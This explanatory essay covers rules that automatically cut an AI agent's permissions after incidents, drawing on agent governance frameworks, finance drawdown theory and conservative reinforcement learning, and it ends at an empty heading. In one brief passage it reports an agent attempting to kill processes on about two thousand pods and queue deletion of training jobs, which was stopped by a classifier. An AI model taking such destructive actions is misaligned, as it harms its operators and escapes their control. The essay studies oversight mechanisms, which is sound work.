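# Shrinking an AI agent's autonomy automatically after incidents or losses

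## What an autonomy budget is and how incidents can shrink it

An AI agent is software, built around an AI model, that acts on someone's behalf by running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Its operator has to decide how much it may do without asking. The operator can set those limits at the start and revisit them whenever someone gets worried. During 2026, several companies and researchers built or proposed formulas, fixed in advance, that automatically take permissions away from the agent as errors, blocked actions or losses accumulate.

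An agent's autonomy budget is the set of permissions it holds at a given time. Depending on the agent, the budget might be a level on a scale, a sum of money, a number of actions or a permitted area of operation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats how much an agent may do alone as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A weak agent with a simple task can have more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every step. So the operator, the party that deploys the agent and answers for its permissions, can shrink the budget without changing the model. The developer, which builds the AI system and may be the same company as the operator, is responsible for the model.

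### The refund agent

Suppose a retailer's agent reads customer complaints and pays refunds on its own, up to $5,000 a day. That limit is the agent's autonomy budget. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance's open specification for governing agents, lists refunds "within limits" among the tasks for an agent that acts first and notifies people afterwards.

An incident is a recorded event during deployment that caused harm or broke a rule, such as the agent refunding a customer who never returned the goods. The loss is the size of the harm, say $400. Where money is a poor measure, a severity scale can be used instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about the company's coding agent, uses a scale from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) through 7 (deleting rows from a live database) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code).

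A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The same post describes one from a long session inside Anthropic, when Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its software). It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

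Now suppose the retailer adopts a contraction rule, meaning a formula that reduces the autonomy budget as incidents or losses accumulate. It sets a loss allowance of $2,000, the accumulated harm it will tolerate before the agent's autonomy falls to its lowest level, and writes:

daily limit = 5,000 × (1 − L / 2,000)

Here L is the total of wrong refunds over the past 30 days, and the limit stays at zero if L goes above 2,000. A wrong refund of $400 lowers the limit to $4,000. Another of $600 brings L to 1,000 and the limit to $2,500. If the agent normally pays out about $3,000 a day, the cut to $4,000 has no noticeable effect, but the cut to $2,500 starts to delay customers, because a budget restricts the agent only when it is below what the agent uses.

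The restoration rule is the condition under which the agent regains lost autonomy. Here, the only condition is time. Thirty days after the $400 mistake, that loss drops out of L and the limit rises to $3,500. The retailer also needs a fallback for the work that the agent may no longer do. Refunds above the limit could wait for an employee, go to a simple script that pays only when the courier has marked the parcel lost, or be postponed until the next day.

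### What a rule can take away

A spending limit is the obvious thing to cut for an agent that handles money, but the retailer has other options. It could:

- remove a tool, so that the agent can issue store credit and no longer send money to a card;
- cap the number of refunds per day;
- narrow the area of operation to domestic orders;
- raise the share of actions that need approval, for instance by requiring a signature on anything above $50.

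The limits in an autonomy budget address different risks. A cap on the number of refunds doesn't limit the size of a mistaken refund, and a spending limit doesn't prevent the agent from emailing one customer's address to another.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a security design for agents that manage company servers, with permissions that vary by action and environment. An agent can change things freely in development, must notify people of changes in staging (the rehearsal copy of the system), and needs approval for changes in production. Deletion needs approval even in development and is forbidden in production. To shrink the agent's autonomy budget, an operator could apply the production rules in every environment.

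### Five choices behind every rule

The retailer has to decide what counts against the budget. It could count wrong refunds or dollars lost, and it could include near misses. The Cloud Security Alliance's specification automatically demotes an agent at the top level after "any significant incident", but someone still has to decide which incidents are significant.

The incident count also depends on who keeps it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws on 695 incidents with deployed agents from two public databases, so it counts only incidents that reached outsiders and were written up. An operator's internal log will have different omissions. For example, a retailer that counts complaints will hear from customers who receive too little but miss the errors that cost it money, because customers who receive too much mostly don't complain. It would need an audit to find those errors.

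The period matters because an old incident is weaker evidence about today's agent than a recent one, particularly if the developer has updated the model since. Under the refund rule, a loss abruptly stops counting on day 31. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) proposes a more gradual approach, in which a trust score starts at 100 and each anomaly lowers it by a penalty that decays exponentially with time.

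Designers differ widely on how steeply autonomy should fall. In that paper's worked example, anomalies carry a weight of 0.2, so they can remove at most 20 of the 100 points, however many occur. By default, *AgentCap* (2026) removes an agent's write authority after two anomalies in a row and moves the agent to an isolated sandbox after three.

Autonomy can return with time, good behaviour or someone's approval. The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme uses a formula to reduce autonomy automatically, but restores it slowly. To reach the top level, an agent must spend eight weeks at the level below without a critical incident. It also needs a completed root-cause analysis, a verified fix and approval from several people, including a risk committee. A design described on AWS's architecture blog uses numerical scores for both demotion and promotion, but sets the score for promotion into a tier five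 points above the score for demotion out of it.

### Rules in use

Claude Code probably has the most widely available rule for shrinking an agent's autonomy. In its auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026, so the rule now applies to many users who don't know about it.

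According to Anthropic's documentation, users cannot change the two thresholds, and approving the one action on the screen fully restores auto mode, so the loss of autonomy is mild. The rule counts near misses rather than harm, since a blocked action never ran. Every block weighs the same, whether the agent was about to wipe a storage bucket or overwrite some history in a code repository. Many blocks may not involve a mistake by the agent at all, because the documentation says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure.

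The fallback also does not help when users run Claude Code unattended, because nobody is there to answer a prompt. When such a run reaches a threshold, the action does not go ahead and Claude keeps working, roughly as it would have without a count. Even when a person is present, it is unclear whether letting them decide makes the work safer, because paid testers in Anthropic's study caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did.

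A more graduated rule runs in the network operations of Microsoft's cloud business. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a team of agents that diagnose and repair network faults, with five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Suggest actions that a human carries out |
| 1, supervised | Act after a human approves |
| 2, monitored | Act alone, with human review afterwards |
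| 3, autonomous | Act alone in approved categories |
| 4, self-improving | Also refine their own procedures |

Malik uses "incident" to mean a fault that the agents repair, and the rule counts the agents' failed repairs. If the failure rate for one category of fault passes a threshold within a time window, the agent drops to a lower level for that category and keeps its level in the others. If failures spike across all categories, the whole system can fall back to level 0. If engineers repeatedly override the agents, this triggers a review and possibly a demotion.

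This differs from Claude Code's rule in two ways. It uses a rate instead of a count, so an agent that handles ten times as many faults does not lose its permissions ten times as fast. It also reduces autonomy only for the kind of case that went wrong. After a run of bad decisions about missing parcels, the refund agent would have to send those cases to an employee but could still refund broken toasters.

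Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults without a person. The paper gives no thresholds and doesn't report how often a demotion has happened or what followed. It is good evidence that someone has built such a rule and runs it at scale, but it doesn't show whether the rule helps.

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced an open-source package that scores each agent's trustworthiness from 0 to 1,000, in five tiers, and adds error budgets and automatic cutoffs. The news site Claw Times, summarising a later Microsoft post, reports that the toolkit restricts an agent's capabilities when its safety rate falls below 99% and lifts the restriction when the rate recovers. The number of operators who have switched this on is unknown.

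### Rules on paper

The cleanest statement of the idea comes from Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*. They borrow the error budget from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. An operator sets a target share of correct decisions, the service-level objective or SLO, and whatever falls short of 100% is the budget for errors:

B = (1 − SLO) × N

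where N is the number of decisions. If the refund agent makes 1,000 decisions a month against a target of 99%, it has ten errors to spend. Policy breaches, cost overruns and actions outside the agent's scope all draw on the budget, alongside ordinary failures. Autonomy at time t is then

a(t) = g(B remaining at t)

with a single condition on g, that it never gives the agent more autonomy when less budget remains. The condition leaves almost everything open. A straight line satisfies it, and so does a cliff at the tenth error, and the refund agent would have a very different month under each. Telukunta and colleagues write that they have run mechanisms like those in their framework at large companies, but none of the paper's three empirical studies tests this one.

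Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, a September survey of AI in software development, calls autonomy "a budgeted privilege" and gives each task three budgets: money, risk and human attention. Among the possible ways of carrying out a task, the operator should choose the plan p that maximises

E[V(p)] − λC(p) − μE[L(p)] − νH(p)

that is, the expected value of the finished work, minus the cost of computing, the expected loss from failure and the human attention consumed, with λ, μ and ν as weights that the organisation sets for itself. This is a way to allocate autonomy before a task starts, and it becomes a contraction rule only indirectly. After a string of wrong refunds the retailer would raise its estimate of L for the plan "pay at once", until "ask an employee" came out ahead in spite of the attention it costs. How far to raise the estimate, the formula leaves to the retailer. Bhati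 presents the whole construct as a hypothesis for others to validate.

### Spending caps and emergency stops

Operators already had two simpler controls that are easy to confuse with a contraction rule. One is the fixed cap. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends budgets per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, with automatic cutoffs. The retailer's $5,000 limit, taken alone, is a fixed cap because it doesn't change after an incident. AWS also recommends slowing an agent down gradually under cost pressure instead of shutting it off. This looks more like contraction, but spending triggers it, so an agent that does flawless work is still slowed down if it spends too much.

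The other is the emergency stop, or kill switch. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for one that lets a person terminate an agent in under a second, and lists it separately from the "circuit breaker" that halts an agent automatically after repeated failures. The separation makes sense because a person can stop an agent for any reason, even if its record is spotless. A circuit breaker depends on the agent's record, so it belongs with the contraction rules. It is the crudest of them because its only step removes all autonomy.

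### Four views

Some people want the operator to commit in advance to a formula that reduces the agent's autonomy as its losses grow, so that the reduction doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to make it at the time. Others prefer judgement, because incidents have different causes and someone should find out what happened before restricting anything. A third group would focus on limits that apply from the first day, because some harms are too large to suffer even once and a rule triggered by losses would take effect too late to prevent them. A fourth group worries that if an agent loses permissions after every report, the people who depend on it will stop filing reports. This group therefore wants reports to carry no automatic penalty.

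## The case for a formula from finance: cutting exposure as losses accumulate

Investors worked on the retailer's problem long before anyone deployed an AI agent. A fund that gives money to a manager can bear only so much loss, and it has to decide how much to leave with the manager after a bad month. Under certain assumptions, the exact answer is that the manager's exposure (the amount at risk in the market) should stay proportional to the loss the fund can still bear, so it shrinks as losses accumulate. Much of this reasoning applies to agents, but some of the assumptions don't.

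### Drawdown, floor and cushion

Let V be the current value of an account and M the highest value it has reached so far. The drawdown is the fall from that peak, as a share of the peak:

d = (M − V) / M

An investor who refuses to lose more than a fifth of the peak has a floor at 80% of M. More generally the floor is αM, where the investor picks α between 0 and 1. The cushion is the distance between the account and its floor:

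C = V − αM

An account that once reached 100 and now holds 90 has a drawdown of 10%, a floor of 80 and a cushion of 10. If it then climbs to 110, the floor moves up to 88 and never comes back down.

### Grossman and Zhou's rule

Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, asked how much such an investor should hold in a risky asset and how much in a safe one. They proved that the best policy keeps exposure proportional to the cushion:

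exposure = m × (V − αM)

Earlier work on portfolio insurance had used a similar formula with a fixed floor. Twenty years later Cherny and Obłój (2013), in *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model*, published a more general solution. With one risky asset, it gives the multiple m as

m = (μ − r) / (σ² × (α + ρ(1 − α)))

Here μ is the risky asset's average yearly return, r the interest rate on the safe asset, σ the volatility of the risky asset and ρ the investor's aversion to risk. If a stock returns six percentage points more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 20%, and an investor has ρ = 2 and a floor at 80% of the peak, then m is 0.06 / (0.04 × 1.2), or 1.25. This investor holds 25 in the stock when the account is at its peak of 100 and 12.5 when it has fallen to 90, and would hold nothing at 80. Without a floor, the same investor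 would always keep 75% of the account in the stock.

The assumptions are strong. The investor feels the same about a 10% loss at every level of wealth and wants expected utility to grow as fast as possible over an unlimited horizon. The stock's average return and volatility are known and never change. Prices move without jumps, and the investor can trade continuously at no cost. Continuous trading protects the floor because the investor sells a little after every small fall and so has almost nothing at risk near the floor.

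If the floor is tied to the peak, the cushion tends to shrink just when the account is doing best. Suppose the account is at its peak of 100 and the floor is 80, which leaves a cushion of 20. If the account gains 1, the floor rises by 0.80 and the cushion grows only to 20.20. If it loses 1, the floor doesn't move and the cushion falls to 19. Gains and losses of the same size therefore shrink the cushion on average, and Grossman and Zhou expect exposure to fall when wealth is at an all-time high. They expect it to rise when wealth is close to the floor.

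Cvitanić and Karatzas soon extended the rule to several risky assets whose returns and volatilities vary over time in a known way. They also linked the problem to an easier one without a floor, and Cherny and Obłój generalised that link to almost any market in which the account doesn't jump to a new high. In Cherny and Obłój's method, the investor first finds the best portfolio for someone with no floor and a somewhat different attitude to risk, then applies its percentage returns to the cushion alone. If that portfolio loses 10% in a day, the investor with the floor loses 10% of the cushion. As long as the portfolio never loses everything, the cushion never runs out. The floor can also be, for example, a constant or a staircase that goes up a step whenever the account passes a threshold.

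Proportional exposure is best for an investor who wants growth. In *Portfolio Benchmarking under Drawdown Constraint and Stochastic Sharpe Ratio*, Agarwal and Sircar (2018) gave their investor the same kind of floor but a different goal, to finish a fixed period with wealth as high as possible relative to its peak. In the basic version of their model, this investor sells the risky asset as wealth nears its peak and builds up a position when wealth is not far above the floor. That is nearly the reverse of Grossman and Zhou's policy. By the same logic, an operator who rated an agent only by how close it was to its best record would want it to stop work whenever it was doing well. How autonomy should change with losses therefore depends on what the operator wants from the agent as well as on the floor.

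### What survives in discrete time

An AI agent acts in separate steps, and its operator adjusts permissions at intervals, perhaps once a day. *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (Klass and Nowicki, 2005) proved that Grossman and Zhou's policy loses its optimal long-run growth in discrete time, when the investor can trade only at intervals. The policy can also let wealth fall below the floor. The investor above, with 25 in the stock and a cushion of 20, would fall below it if the stock lost more than 80% before the next chance to sell.

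Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, found exactly what keeps an account above its floor in this setting. The result requires a known bound on how bad the next return can be, but makes no assumption about how likely any particular return is. The account respects its drawdown limit on every possible path if and only if, at every step, the worst possible next loss is no larger than the cushion. Trading costs count as part of the loss. The proof goes as follows:

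1. After the next step, the account must be at or above its floor. The floor may have moved by then, because the step may have set a new peak.
2. A new peak can't cause a breach. The account's value then equals the peak, and the floor is only a fraction of the peak. So the investor only needs to check the old floor.
3. The account stays above the old floor after every possible return if it does so after the worst one. In symbols, V minus the worst loss must be at least αM.
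4. Rearranging, the worst loss must be at most V − αM, which is the cushion.
5. If this holds at every step, the account never falls through the floor. If it fails at some step, at least one possible return would cause a breach.

Hsieh's argument for proportional exposure also relies on the fact that doubling an investment doubles its worst possible loss. If the investment can lose at most half its value, the largest safe exposure is twice the cushion, so it halves when the cushion halves. The theorem gives a ceiling on exposure, and the investor may take less at any step.

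With a peak of 100, a floor of 80 and a worst loss of half the exposure, the ceiling looks like this:

| Value of the account | Cushion | Permitted exposure | Worst next loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 84 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An investor who always takes the full permitted exposure can lose the whole cushion in one step. If 40 is at stake and 20 is lost, the account falls to its floor, and the investor is no longer allowed to take the risks that could raise it again. At half the permitted exposure, each worst-case loss halves the cushion, from 20 to 10, then to 5, then to 2.5. The cushion never reaches zero, but after a few such losses the exposure may be too small to be of much use.

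Hsieh also compares the cushion rule with a fixed exposure, and I think this comparison is the best argument for contraction from finance.

Suppose the investor must keep the same fraction of the account at risk throughout and still survive ten worst losses in a row without falling more than 20%. Each loss can then be at most 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or 2.2% of the account, so the investor can put only about 4.4 of an initial 100 at risk. An investor who will cut back after losses can start with 40. Similarly, an operator who commits to shrinking an agent's autonomy after losses can safely grant it far more autonomy at the start.

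Hsieh proves that the best cushion policy earns at least as much on average as any fixed-fraction policy under the same drawdown limit, provided that returns are independent from one step to the next. In simulations using daily returns from a US share fund and a US government bond fund between January 2015 and July 2026, the cushion policy had the higher expected return at every drawdown limit above zero. The simulations drew their returns from the same data used to set the worst case, so no simulated return could be worse than the assumed worst case.

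Real funds use cruder rules. According to eFinancialCareers, citing the Wall Street Journal, the hedge fund Millennium halves a manager's capital after a 5% loss and will probably dismiss the manager at 7.5%. If 7.5% is the floor, a manager down 5% has used two-thirds of the cushion, and a proportional rule would leave a third of the capital instead of half. Millennium's rival Citadel has no strict stop-loss, according to eFinancialCareers' *Hedge fund Millennium spells out why zombie portfolio managers exist*. So even in finance, where losses are easy to measure, large firms disagree about whether to cut capital by formula.

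### The refund agent's cushion

The retailer's contraction rule is already a cushion rule. Its daily limit is 5,000 × (1 − L / 2,000), which equals 2.5 × (2,000 − L). The cushion is 2,000 − L, the loss allowance minus recent wrong refunds.

Under Hsieh's condition, a multiple of 2.5 is safe only if at most 40% of a day's payments can be wrong. If a fraudster finds a message that makes the agent approve every claim, the agent could pay out $5,000 on the first day, two and a half times the loss allowance. To keep that loss within the allowance, the retailer would have to start the daily limit at $2,000. A third of the agent's usual $3,000 a day would then go to the fallback even before any losses occurred.

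The condition also assumes that the retailer knows about each loss before it sets the next limit, but an audit may find a wrong refund weeks later. Mohammadi (2026) simulated such delays in *The Irreversibility Budget*. Fifty purchasing agents, each with a cap of $50,000 per order, worked for a company that would tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure in a trading day. A price alert then made all of them more likely to buy at the same time. With only the individual caps, exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. With an automatic cutoff based on observed losses, exposure ended at 1.03 times the limit when losses were visible immediately, and at 2.2 times when they took fifty time steps to appear.

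A shared ledger did better, keeping the company within its limit in every run, but it let through only 14% of the purchases that followed the alert. Before each purchase, it set aside a cautious estimate of the loss and refused the purchase if too little budget remained. Like Hsieh's condition, the ledger compares a possible loss with the remaining cushion before anyone acts. A rule that cuts autonomy only after harm occurs gives a weaker guarantee, even if it uses the same formula.

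Many of an agent's actions also can't be scaled down like investments. The retailer can halve a spending limit, but deleting the customer database is all or nothing. For actions like this, the operator can still apply the basic condition that the agent may act alone while the worst loss fits within the cushion. As the cushion shrinks, the agent loses autonomy in steps, starting with the most dangerous actions. With $1,000 of cushion left, the refund agent could still pay a $900 claim but would have to send a $1,500 claim to an employee.

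### Whether good work should pay for harm

An agent has no obvious equivalent of an investor's wealth, which rises and falls. The retailer could count only the agent's losses against the allowance, as its current rule does. The account would then never reach a new peak, so Grossman and Zhou's moving floor would become a fixed one. Any agent that makes mistakes will eventually use up a fixed allowance, so the retailer would need another way to renew it, such as the 30-day window.

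Alternatively, the retailer could credit the agent with the value it creates. Bhati's formula for choosing between plans similarly subtracts expected losses from the value of the finished work. Suppose the agent starts with $10,000 in a notional account and a floor of $8,000, which gives the same cushion of $2,000. Each correct refund adds $2 for the staff time it saves. After 5,000 correct refunds, even if all were easy cases, the account holds $20,000. If the floor is still $8,000, the agent could then wrongly pay out $12,000, possibly in a single refund, before losing all its autonomy.

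Raising the floor as the peak rises limits this. At 80% of the peak, the floor would now be $16,000 and the cushion $4,000. The retailer could also raise the floor in steps, as Cherny and Obłój's solution allows, so employees don't have to track a number that changes with every refund.

Investors have good reason to dislike a rising floor, because it can slow long-run growth. Cherny and Obłój (2013) proved in *Optimal portfolios of a long-term investor with floor or drawdown constraints* that a floor set independently of the investor's own peak does not reduce long-run growth, so long as some available investment could stay above it. By contrast, for the investor with the stock described earlier, the formula in their other paper shows that a floor at 80% of the peak lowers the risk-adjusted growth rate from 2.25% to 0.75% a year above interest.

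This cost matters less to the retailer. An investor with a larger cushion can invest more and let the profits compound, but customers claim about $3,000 a day however large the agent's cushion is. The growth result also applies to an infinite horizon, and an agent may not keep the same model for long. So if the retailer credits good work at all, it should also raise the floor. A long clean record might still justify more autonomy, because it is evidence that the agent is reliable, but that is a separate argument from letting the value of its work offset harm.

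Credit for recovered losses is easier to defend. When the retailer gets a wrong refund back from the customer, the loss has shrunk, and Mohammadi's ledger restores budget after a successful recovery.

### Harms without a common unit

A cushion makes sense only if losses can be added. In one week the refund agent might pay a false claim for $400, email a customer's address to a stranger and refuse a refund to someone who was owed one. A severity scale ranks these incidents but doesn't make them additive. On Anthropic's scale, two incidents rated 5 aren't necessarily as bad as one source-code leak, rated 10.

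Mohammadi allows the charge for an action to have several components when money, data loss, downtime and legal exposure have no common unit. An operator could then keep a separate cushion for each and let the agent act only when the action fits within every cushion. The guarantee still holds, but someone has to decide, without help from the mathematics, how much data loss to tolerate.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows from insurance and prices each of an agent's actions against a safe default, such as drafting a large refund for a person to approve. The agent may act if the price fits within a reserve. In four test settings, the reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, so an operator can't simply reuse one job's reserve for another. Chen puts actions that bind a third party in a separate class, even when they also move money,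 because reversing someone else's obligation can't be priced. Their safe default is to hand the decision to a person.

Harm to third parties is a more general problem for the financial argument. Grossman and Zhou's investor owns the account, chooses α and accepts the risk of loss in return for growth. With the refund agent, the retailer sets the loss allowance and gains from faster refunds, but a customer whose address leaks never agreed to the risk. That customer's loss may not appear in the retailer's accounts. If it doesn't, the cushion stays the same and the agent keeps its full autonomy. The financial model fits overpaid refunds well because the retailer loses its own money, but it doesn't fit leaks or wrongful refusals. The retailer's savings shouldn't offset those harms unless it compensates the customers.

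## The case for a formula from machine learning: conservative bandits, constrained reinforcement learning and conformal controllers

Hsieh's investor needs to know how bad the next return could be, and Grossman and Zhou's investor also needs to know the average return. The operator of a new agent may know neither. The operator has to find out how good the agent is by letting it work, and some of the agent's mistakes will lose money. Machine learning researchers have developed several formulas that limit these losses. Most of them rely on a baseline policy, a known and acceptable way of acting that the learning system is compared with and can return to. For the refund agent, the baseline policy could be to have an employee decide every claim.

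### Exploring without falling far behind

A bandit problem is a simple model of learning by trial and error. In each round, a learner picks one of several options and receives a reward. It never sees what rewards the other options would have given, so it has to try some that may turn out badly. Researchers measure its performance by regret, the total shortfall in reward compared with picking the best option every time.

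Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, added a default option, which is the baseline policy, and a limit on how far the learner may fall behind it. They imagine a company that wants to test new content for its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. If the default's expected reward is μ₀ per round, the learner's total expected reward after t rounds must be at least

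(1 − α) × μ₀ × t

and this must hold after every round. For the company, α is 0.1. Whatever the learner has earned above the requirement is slack that it can spend on experiments.

Suppose the default earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds, the total is 100 and the requirement is 90, so the learner has a slack of 10. A round that earns nothing leaves the total unchanged but raises the requirement by 0.9. The learner can therefore go through at most 11 such rounds, which raise the requirement to 99.9 against a total of 100. It then has to return to the default, which rebuilds slack at only 0.1 per round.

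The learner doesn't know the true expected rewards, so it can't compute its slack exactly. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, works from cautious estimates. In each round it does the following:

1. For every option, it computes a range of plausible expected rewards from the results so far. The range narrows as the learner tries the option more often.
2. It picks as its candidate the option with the highest upper end, because that option might be the best. (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound".)
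3. It estimates the slack that would remain if it played the candidate, valuing every experiment so far, and the candidate itself, at the lower end of its range.
4. If the estimate is zero or more, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the default.

This works as both a contraction rule and a restoration rule. Bad results use up slack and take away the learner's freedom to experiment, and rounds spent on the default restore that freedom. The restriction is all-or-nothing, since the learner may try anything while it has enough slack but can't experiment at all when it doesn't.

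With a probability that the operator chooses in advance, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round, and its regret over n rounds is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀)

where K is the number of alternatives to the default and L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret that ordinary UCB incurs with no constraint at all. The second is the price of safety. Halving α doubles it, but it hardly grows with time, so over a long deployment it becomes a small part of the total. Wu and colleagues also proved that any algorithm that satisfies the constraint must, in some environment, pay a price of order K / (αμ₀). No cleverer rule can avoid it.

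A more obvious approach is to play the default until there is enough slack to cover all future experiments, and only then start learning. That multiplies the whole regret by a factor of order 1 / (αμ₀), which is 20 when α is 0.1 and μ₀ is 0.5. This gives an operator a good reason not to keep an agent under full supervision for a long fixed trial. An operator that can return to the baseline policy whenever results are poor can let the agent act alone much earlier and lose little in the long run.

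### Expected losses and actual ones

The constraint applies to expected reward, so a learner that picks a good option but has bad luck can earn less than the required amount without breaking the rule. Conservative UCB also uses a loss only as evidence about an option. If an option has paid well 5,000 times, one failure hardly moves the lower end of its range, and the learner carries on as before. That is sensible for finding the best option, but a retailer with a loss allowance wants to limit the money it actually loses.

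Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, applied the constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives. Their algorithm experiments only if the total would still meet the requirement after a round that yields nothing, so the guarantee holds with certainty. This is equivalent to Hsieh's condition that the worst possible next loss must fit within the cushion. The loss in performance is modest, since the expected number of default rounds never exceeds a fixed limit, however long the learner runs. However, the method requires knowing the default's reward, or at least the limits within which it varies.

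*SHPRR* (2026) also limits actual shortfalls. It gives the learner a fixed budget for its total shortfall against the baseline, which the learner must stay within at every step, and caps the number of trials. Without the cap, the learner could experiment forever, because a good option earns more than the baseline and refills the budget.

Du and colleagues assume that the worst round yields nothing, but a wrong refund is a large loss. Suppose each claim an employee settles is worth $2 to the retailer and, with α at 0.1, adds $0.20 of slack. A wrong refund of $400 would use up $401.80 of slack, so employees would have to settle 2,009 claims before the agent could decide a single $400 claim alone. After one mistake, they would have to settle another 2,009. A guarantee that holds with certainty is therefore practical only where a typical mistake costs about as much as a typical success brings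 in.

It is also odd that the employees build up the slack that the agent uses. After a bad week, the agent gets its autonomy back because the employees have done good work in the meantime, even if nobody has shown that the agent has improved.

The operator may have only a rough idea of what its baseline earns. Wu and colleagues found that learning this along the way barely changes the regret bound. In *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, Cheng (2026) noticed that a learner can count the same uncertainty twice if it makes separate cautious estimates of a candidate and of the baseline. Estimating the difference between them directly let Cheng's learner use the baseline much less often.

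Other extensions bring the model closer to real work. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) allows the best option to vary from round to round, as it would if some claims concerned lost parcels and others broken toasters. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers feedback that shows only which of two results someone prefers. Using the contextual algorithm unchanged in this setting can produce regret that grows in proportion to time, so the learner may never settle on the best option. An operator that borrows one of these formulas therefore has to check that its feedback is the kind the proof assumes.

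### When a mistake outlasts the decision

Reinforcement learning drops the assumption in bandit problems that a choice has no effect on later options. The learner's actions change its situation, called the state, and it has to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

The slack argument may not hold in reinforcement learning, as Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) explained in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Each round played by the baseline adds slack in a bandit problem, but in reinforcement learning the baseline may have to start from a state that it would never have reached by itself. Suppose the refund agent has approved doubtful claims for a month and fraudsters have noticed. The employees who take over will face more false claims than if they had done the work all along. Their results may fall short of the requirement, so slack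 can keep shrinking even though the agent no longer decides anything.

Garcelon and colleagues also considered a guarantee on actual rewards and rejected it. In their setting the baseline's rewards are random too, so even the best possible policy can fall behind the baseline through bad luck. Allowing for luck would require a margin that grows with the square root of time. They instead compared the expected rewards of the learner's chosen policies with those of the baseline.

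The algorithm meets this condition with high probability and, over long periods, learns about as fast as one without the constraint. But over T steps it may have to use the baseline on the order of √T times, while a bandit learner needs it a roughly constant number of times. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, the conservative learner never broke the condition, while the unconstrained one broke it for a significant part of the early period.

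The proof relies on the strong assumption that every policy will eventually reach every state from any other, which means that no mistake is permanent. But if an agent deletes a database that has no backup, neither it nor an employee can undo the deletion. Where such mistakes are possible, the theory does not guarantee that falling back on the baseline will make up for the damage.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, object to letting an agent save up slack for later use. They consider tasks that come in separate episodes, such as a robot's walk from one place to another. A long run of good walks doesn't make it acceptable for the robot to wreck itself on the next one. They therefore require the expected reward of every episode to stay above a threshold.

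At each step of an episode, the algorithm follows the baseline policy with some probability and a more ambitious policy otherwise. It sets that probability so that a pessimistic estimate of the episode's reward stays above the threshold. As the learner gathers data, its estimates become more precise and it can use the ambitious policy more often. The long-run regret is still close to the best possible. For the retailer, the agent would start with a small share of the decisions and get more as the evidence improves. The rule keeps no running total of losses, and good work never offsets harm.

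### A price on violations

In conservative bandits, one number measures both success and harm. A constrained Markov decision process separates them. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward for the task and a separate safety cost. The learner looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total safety cost] ≤ d

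where d is the safety budget. The retailer could use the value of fast refunds as the reward and wrong payments as the safety cost, without pretending that one is a negative amount of the other.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price on the safety cost. The learner maximises

E[total reward] − λ × (E[total safety cost] − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is zero or more. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "a learned price of constraint violation". If the safety cost is over budget, the price rises, and once the policy is comfortably within the budget, the price can fall. It plays the same part as the weight on expected losses in Bhati's formula, except that experience sets it instead of the organisation.

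A price on expected losses has an advantage over a lower daily spending limit because it reduces the agent's autonomy first where the risk is greatest relative to the benefit, while the limit would delay easy and doubtful claims alike. Suppose that paying a claim at once is worth $2 to the retailer, and that the expected loss is $0.10 on an easy claim and $0.50 on a doubtful one. At a price of 1, the agent should pay both immediately. If losses push the price up to 5, paying the easy claim at once is still worth a net $1.50, but paying the doubtful one is worth −$0.50, so it goes to an employee.

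The simple penalty update can swing between too lax and too strict. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) aimed to dampen these swings. The method has also spread beyond robots. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) computes a penalty from a small set of examples and uses it to steer a language model's answers without retraining the model. But a penalty that is computed once and never updated doesn't respond to later incidents.

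The constraint also covers only the expected total, so a learner can satisfy it by taking large risks in some situations and very few in others. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sauté RL* that landing safely 99% of the time isn't good enough for an airliner. They saw the problem in a simulation in which the learner had to balance a double pendulum. Learners trained to limit the average safety cost favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average stayed within the limit, but individual runs went well over it.

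### A budget in the agent's view

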